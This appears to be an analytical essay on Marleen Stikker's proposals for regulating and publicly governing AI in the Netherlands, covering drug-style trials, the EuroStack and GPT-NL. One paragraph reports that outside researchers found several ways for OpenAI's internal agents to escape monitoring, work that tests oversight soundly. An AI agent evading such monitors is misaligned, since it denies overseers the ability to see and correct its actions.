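Stikker proposes treating AI as society treats medicines. A drug maker runs an extensive trial, an ethics committee reviews it, and researchers monitor the effects. Regulators such as the Dutch Medicines Evaluation Board and the European Medicines Agency supervise the process. She told Cursor that nobody says we must take a new drug at once or miss the boat. In the Senate she said medicine is the only field that introduces AI decently, because of these checks. Elsewhere, AI has entered personnel systems, office software and schools before anyone has decided whether it should be on the market, and society has to learn to live with it.

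Zaga, Guest, Dobbe and colleagues (2025) share her view. In *Thoughtfully Shaping Our Digital Future*, an open letter to Dutch politicians, they argue that AI should get no special treatment in law, and that strong regulation gave us safe aviation and effective medical treatments. They also want a scientific procedure for checking sellers' claims about AI before the state spends money on it. Their agreement with Stikker is not entirely independent, as Dobbe is on the board of PublicSpaces, which Waag helped to start.

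AI companies do test their products and sometimes act on the results. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. They also give outsiders some access. The evaluation group METR reported in October that two researchers had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and had found several ways for an agent to escape notice. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring.

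Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had promised the White House they would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to measure against.

AI companies pay for these audits, just as drug makers pay for their trials. But a drug maker must show that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use, and a regulator can refuse approval. The American commitments are voluntary, and no auditor can keep a model off the market. European law goes further by requiring makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need permission to release a model. The AI Act also has stricter rules for AI in hiring and education, two of the areas Stikker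 named in the Senate. Dassen notes that in May 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses by a year.

The comparison fits some uses of AI better than others. A school system could test an AI tutor on some classes and compare them with the rest, and a regulator could then approve it for that age group. A general chatbot is harder to test this way because it has no stated use and its maker changes it every few months. Approval before sale would also come too late for the hazards that worry Bengio and Hinton, because a company can run a dangerous agent internally without selling it. Regulators would have to step in earlier, as they do with drugs, which need approval before a company first tests them on people. Stikker's proposal would then be much like the licensing Bengio and Hinton want, and a little like the agency Altman proposed in 2023.

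"I do not want to appeal for a ban on AI", she said in 2023, asking only for control over how new technology enters society. Stikker (2023) likewise calls technology neither inherently good nor bad. Her rule would still have kept ChatGPT off the market until the trials were finished, perhaps for years, and people who would have benefited would have had to wait.

Trials are also expensive, which favours large companies. Stikker told the senators that the conglomerates she fears include "big pharma" as well as big tech. Decades of oversight by ethics committees and strict regulators have made pharmaceutical products safer without changing who owns them.

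## Publicly governed AI: what she proposes and whether it can work

Stikker also cares about ownership because the owner of a service can switch it off. In her position paper of May 2025, she wrote that Dutch computers, and with them society and the economy, would come to a halt if Donald Trump, Elon Musk or JD Vance wanted it. Government bodies, universities and companies have handed almost all their systems to big tech, so they can no longer count on access to their own email and documents.

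The senators already had in mind the case of the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, who had lost his Microsoft email account because of American sanctions against him. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court itself. In the autumn of 2025, the court chose to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

A supplier can do such damage faster when the customer rents its technology than when the customer owns it. An organisation can lose software or an AI model that it rents over the internet in a day, while programs and chips on its own premises keep running until they need updates or replacement. Stikker's warning therefore applies especially to generative AI, because most organisations use it only through a company's servers.

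### From raw materials to applications

Her remedy starts from the "stack", the layers of technology that each depend on the one below. The EuroStack is a strategic framework for reducing Europe's dependence on foreign technology at every layer. The Public Stack, which Waag has worked on since 2019, is a model for building the same layers on public values. Stikker's paper and her testimony to the Senate give roughly this picture:

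| Layer | Europe's position, in Stikker's view | Alternatives she names |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials and chips | Hardly any raw materials; the Dutch firm ASML makes chip machines, but the US limits what it may sell | None |
| Cables, telecoms and satellites | Lost ground and missed chances | None |
| Data centres and cloud | Dependent on a few American firms | Cloud Kootwijk, an initiative for Dutch cloud providers |
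| Data and AI models | A lot of catching up to do | Data commons, GPT-NL |
| Software and applications | Dominated by Microsoft and Google | Nextcloud, Proton, Matrix |

AI depends on several of these layers, because a model needs data, a data centre and chips. GPT-NL, for example, is a Dutch model, but its builders trained it on chips from the American company Nvidia. Stikker's alternatives are most mature in the top layers, where switching is easiest.

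Private companies could build a complete EuroStack, but Stikker doesn't want them to. As with data, she wants the critical resources to be a commons. Otherwise, she warns, a handful of European big tech firms will lock customers in again. She also distrusts venture capital, because its investors eventually want to sell, often to a company that Europe is trying to escape. She told the senators that such sales lead to "the maw of Amazon".

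The legal scholar Reijer Passchier, who testified beside her, agreed that a European big tech would give Europe America's problem in thirty years. He later said that Microsoft had in effect taken over the French AI company Mistral and that current competition law could do little to stop such purchases. In fact, Microsoft had bought only a small stake, and ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder in September 2025. Mistral complicates Stikker's argument, because a Dutch ministry that used its models would depend less on Washington but would still depend on a private company. Training leading models also costs so much that Europe may have to choose between a few large firms of its own and none.

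### Foundations, associations and trusts

Stikker doesn't want the state to run everything either. According to the Eerste Kamer, she reminded the senators that in the 1950s people normally organised things in foundations, associations and trusts, and said it would take real effort to bring that back. A foundation has a stated purpose and no shareholders, an association's members choose its board, and a trust's trustees manage property for someone else's benefit. For cloud services she described a "beehive model", in which several companies use common standards to jointly provide what Amazon provides alone.

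She did not tell the senators who would sit on the board of a foundation that held a Dutch language model, or how Dutch speakers could remove the board's members. A foundation also offers weaker protection than she suggests. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, but it needed billions for computing power and took the money from investors. Since a restructuring in October 2025, its foundation has owned only about a quarter of the company, although it still appoints the board. A Dutch foundation that needed as much capital could lose ownership in the same way, so her plan depends heavily on lasting public money.

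### What she asks of the government

Stikker wants government rules and tenders to require open standards and interoperable products. Customers could then combine products from different suppliers and leave a supplier without losing their data. She expects new companies to comply first and win the contracts, while big tech delays because interoperability undermines its business model.

Buyers would also have to judge each offer on strategic autonomy. Stikker said that directors sometimes ask her how their organisation became so dependent, and she answers that they were wrong to tell their staff to choose on cost. Many IT staff trained on Microsoft, Google or Amazon products and will say that switching is impossible, so she wants to retrain them. She also said that when the lower house called for a pause in the move to American clouds, European providers replied that they could supply what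 was missing if someone ordered it. A government is large enough to place that first order. But her claim that billions in licence fees could go to European firms is hard to check, because it isn't clear how much the Netherlands spends on cloud computing in a year, as Marietje Schaake told the same hearing.

She proposes a Dutch Sovereign Tech Fund modelled on Germany's, which pays to maintain open-source software that many others rely on. She would also expand NLnet, a Dutch foundation that supports open internet projects, and provide ongoing funding for public AI, meaning AI whose models, data or computing power are under democratic oversight and serve public purposes. Grants like NLnet's suit software better than language models, which need a great deal of money at once.

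Finally, Stikker wants an environmental impact assessment for AI. The Dutch have argued for years about how many pigs and cows their nitrogen limits allow, and she asks whether they should likewise decide which uses of data to allow. The assessment would cover land, energy and water, and whether a data centre serves foreign companies or shared Dutch needs. It would require figures that companies often withhold. Schaake said that one company might report its worldwide electricity use for a year and another might report nothing. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy use for regulators, but not for the public.

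Stikker would combine these tests in one check. Any ministry that plans to spend money has to satisfy the finance ministry, and she wants plans for data, software and AI to be examined just as strictly for their effects on autonomy and the environment.

She took a similar line in advice for the formation of a new cabinet. Stikker, Dobbe and Mügge argued in *Responsible and sustainable digitisation instead of a narrow focus on AI* that the AI economy must serve society and not the other way round. Stikker had complained to the Senate that the government spends heavily on its own digitalisation and nothing on that of society, which leaves care organisations, cultural institutions and clubs dependent on big tech. PublicSpaces (2025) made much the same point on behalf of more than two thousand public and civic organisations in a letter of 27 November 2025 to Buma, who was leading the cabinet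 negotiations.

### GPT-NL as a test case

In 2025 Stikker told Boekman that GPT-NL was an example of public AI, a fair language model that uses no stolen data and pays the rights holders. The research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute, and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and schools, have been building it since late 2023. According to TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), they had 13.5 million euros of public money and about 25 people.

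The GPT-NL team first had to find suppliers of text. The National Library gave works that are out of copyright, and TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) also names the Dutch central bank and the Utrecht archives as suppliers. In July 2025 the association of commercial news publishers joined. Silicon Canals reports that the association's archives contain over 20 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The team removed email addresses and telephone numbers before training and built filters for information about public figures, according to Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026).

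Suppliers can join a Content Board, which gives them a say in the model's future, and rights holders receive part of the revenue. Even when suppliers take part willingly, their consent to AI training is hard to withdraw. The team had planned to let them leave whenever they liked, but it could not keep retraining the model. A supplier that leaves now either has its text blocked from the model's answers or keeps receiving payment until the next version comes out.

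Stikker's complaint that the project forgot to invite the people who supply its text is only partly right. TNO describes early meetings with libraries, universities, media companies and heritage institutions, and CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026) dates the National Library's seat on the Content Board to 2024, a year before she spoke. But these are all institutions, and TNO's account does not mention novelists or translators taking part on their own behalf.

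Stikker was right that GPT-NL had too little money. According to March slides from GPT-NL (2026), the builders trained the model on 88 Nvidia chips. They ran about 540 billion tokens through it three times, and each pass took roughly six weeks, for a total of some 285,000 chip-hours. Meta reported more than 30 million chip-hours, about a hundred times as many, for the largest Llama model it released in 2024. OpenAI reportedly spent 6.7 billion dollars on research and development in the first half of 2025, which is equivalent to GPT-NL's entire budget about every ten hours.

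The results reflect this. TNO says GPT-NL summarises better than older models such as "ChatGPT-3". Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* takes that name to mean GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. A user who wants the best available chatbot has no reason to choose GPT-NL, and the team says it isn't trying to compete with the leading models. GPT-NL is meant for organisations that want to run a model on their own servers because their documents are confidential. The Forensic Institute, for instance, is testing whether a version trained further on forensic data sorts evidence better than the models it uses now.

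In February 2026 GPT‑NL existed only as a trial version with five test projects, although CIO Platform carried the headline *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026). The interior ministry paid for three of the projects, and the other two were at TNO and the Forensic Institute, so no outside customer had yet chosen the model. The National Library began a study in June, and by November the newspaper publisher DPG Media was trying the model in a newsroom. TNO had promised a wider release in the second half of 2026, but none had come to light by early December. TNO, one of GPT‑NL's builders, itself depends on big tech for everyday work. Its policy for generative AI is "Copilot, tenzij", meaning Microsoft's assistant unless there is a reason to use something else.

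GPT-NL is also only partly open. The code is open source, but users need a licence for the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, according to TNO's *GPT‑NL*. This lets TNO tell users when a supplier has withdrawn its data, which it could not do if anyone could download the model anonymously. In contrast, on 4 December 2026 the European collaboration OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B with its weights, training code, logs and much of its data, according to WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026). Stikker wants both openness and control for the people who supply the words, but GPT-NL had to give up some openness to provide that control.

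One of Stikker's arguments for a Dutch model, that American software is poor at Dutch, has weakened. Van der Meulen (2026, *Les chatbots parlent-ils vraiment néerlandais ?*) finds that commercial chatbots now handle Dutch well, though not always its cultural context. Lawful data and control are now the stronger reasons for GPT-NL.

Those two reasons can lead to different choices. *Samen, slimmer, sterker* (2026), a paper for the Dutch parliament that draws on the defence ministry's data science centre, favours adding data to existing open models over training one from scratch. An organisation that downloads such a model can keep using it whatever the maker or its government decides, so it gets much of the autonomy at a fraction of the cost. But the organisation also inherits whatever the maker did to obtain the training data. Only those who think that matters as much as Stikker does need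 to train a model from scratch, as GPT-NL's developers did.

### Convenience, rules and speed

De Vries, a senator for the small Protestant party SGP, doubted that people would switch to the alternatives Stikker proposed. Big tech has large research departments and can offer conveniences that smaller firms can't, he said, and people already give up their privacy for ten cents off a jar of peanut butter. Passchier had told the senators that big tech companies make profits of up to 100 billion dollars a year. Stikker agreed that alternatives must be just as easy to use. She thought good design could achieve this, and pointed to people who had moved from WhatsApp to Signal.

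Signal supports her case for foundations, because a non-profit runs it and it works well. But the non-profit is American and rents servers from Amazon, among others, and most Dutch people still use WhatsApp. Messaging is a fairly simple product that a small team can perfect. With a language model, much of what users notice comes from computing power and data, and good design can't make up for having a hundred times less of them.

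Prins, a Christian Democrat, cited a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, who had said that Europe's own rules hold back innovation. Stikker had already argued in her opening statement that this depends on the rule, and that a duty to be interoperable is a crowbar that opens the market to newcomers. Her argument is convincing for interoperability but much less so for her other demands, since an environmental assessment, trials before release and a near-total ban on collecting data would all take a start-up time or money. Passchier himself said that start-ups now need lawyers and compliance officers before they get to any technology, and that big tech can absorb this far more easily.

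Van de Sanden, of the liberal VVD, asked why the EU's existing laws on privacy, platforms and AI were not enough. Stikker answered that nearly all of them treat the digital world as a consumer market and do not address the business model. Schaake answered, perhaps better, that rules can steer companies but cannot create an alternative to them.

Outside the Senate, the argument for speed has powerful supporters. KickstartAI (2026), a foundation set up by the retailer Ahold Delhaize, the bank ING, the airline KLM and the railway company NS, told parliament that the Netherlands' greatest shortcoming is in actually using AI. It helps organisations build working applications in two to three weeks, for instance to reduce food waste or spot unattended objects in stations. It wants room to experiment instead of "stifling" rules beforehand. Delay does have drawbacks, and a hospital that could use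 AI to prevent an overcrowded emergency department shouldn't have to wait for a European chip industry. But none of these examples requires a particular supplier, so a government could encourage such projects and still insist on contracts that let the customer leave.

KickstartAI also cites a survey in which only 36 percent of Dutch people thought AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 83 percent in China. It sees this as a sign that the Netherlands is falling behind. Stikker could reply that people who distrust a product may want better evidence before they use it.

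### What the government has taken up

The government has accepted much of her diagnosis. In December 2025 the Dutch cabinet promised in its *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025) to combine the state's purchasing power to strengthen strategic autonomy and to rely less on a small number of suppliers. The Netherlands, Germany, France and Italy had also set up a European consortium for digital commons, where projects can apply for funding and support. This comes close to her Sovereign Tech Fund, though at European level. A publicly funded "AI factory" in Groningen is meant to help companies, researchers and public bodies develop and test AI.

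The cabinet did not adopt her economic proposals. It wanted to keep the EU's digital rules but simplify them, help European start-ups grow, and continue to work with the United States on AI. The next coalition made AI and digitalisation one of the four priorities of its industrial policy, according to the Rathenau Instituut, and announced a Dutch Digital Service modelled on Estonia. That body could carry out the check on technology plans that Stikker wants, but the coalition has asked it to improve the government's own services. GPT-NL has kept official support. Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026) reports that the interior ministry is leading projects to test and develop it further.

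On the environment, the government chose a programme, the *Actieprogramma Duurzame Digitalisering 2026-2028*, instead of an assessment. The programme presents sustainable digitalisation mainly as a way to stay competitive. The economic affairs ministry's Directie Digitale Economie left out quantitative targets for the time being because a caretaker cabinet was then in office.

Stikker told the senators that an organisation guided by strategic autonomy could shed most of its dependencies in two to five years. Van Gasteren, of the farmers' party BBB, guessed that the whole plan would take ten years or perhaps twenty. They were probably thinking of different layers of the technology. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which announced its departure from Microsoft's office software in 2021, moved more than 40,000 mailboxes to open-source programs within about six months in 2025. Five years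 is therefore realistic for email and documents if a government is committed to the change.

The Dutch government had not done so. In late 2025 its tax administration confirmed that it would move to Microsoft 365 because it saw no suitable European alternative. Stikker had predicted this answer from IT departments almost word for word. For chips and raw materials she named no alternative at all, and Van Gasteren's guess looks more accurate. AI models fall somewhere in between, and GPT-NL took more than two years from its launch to reach a trial version with five test projects.
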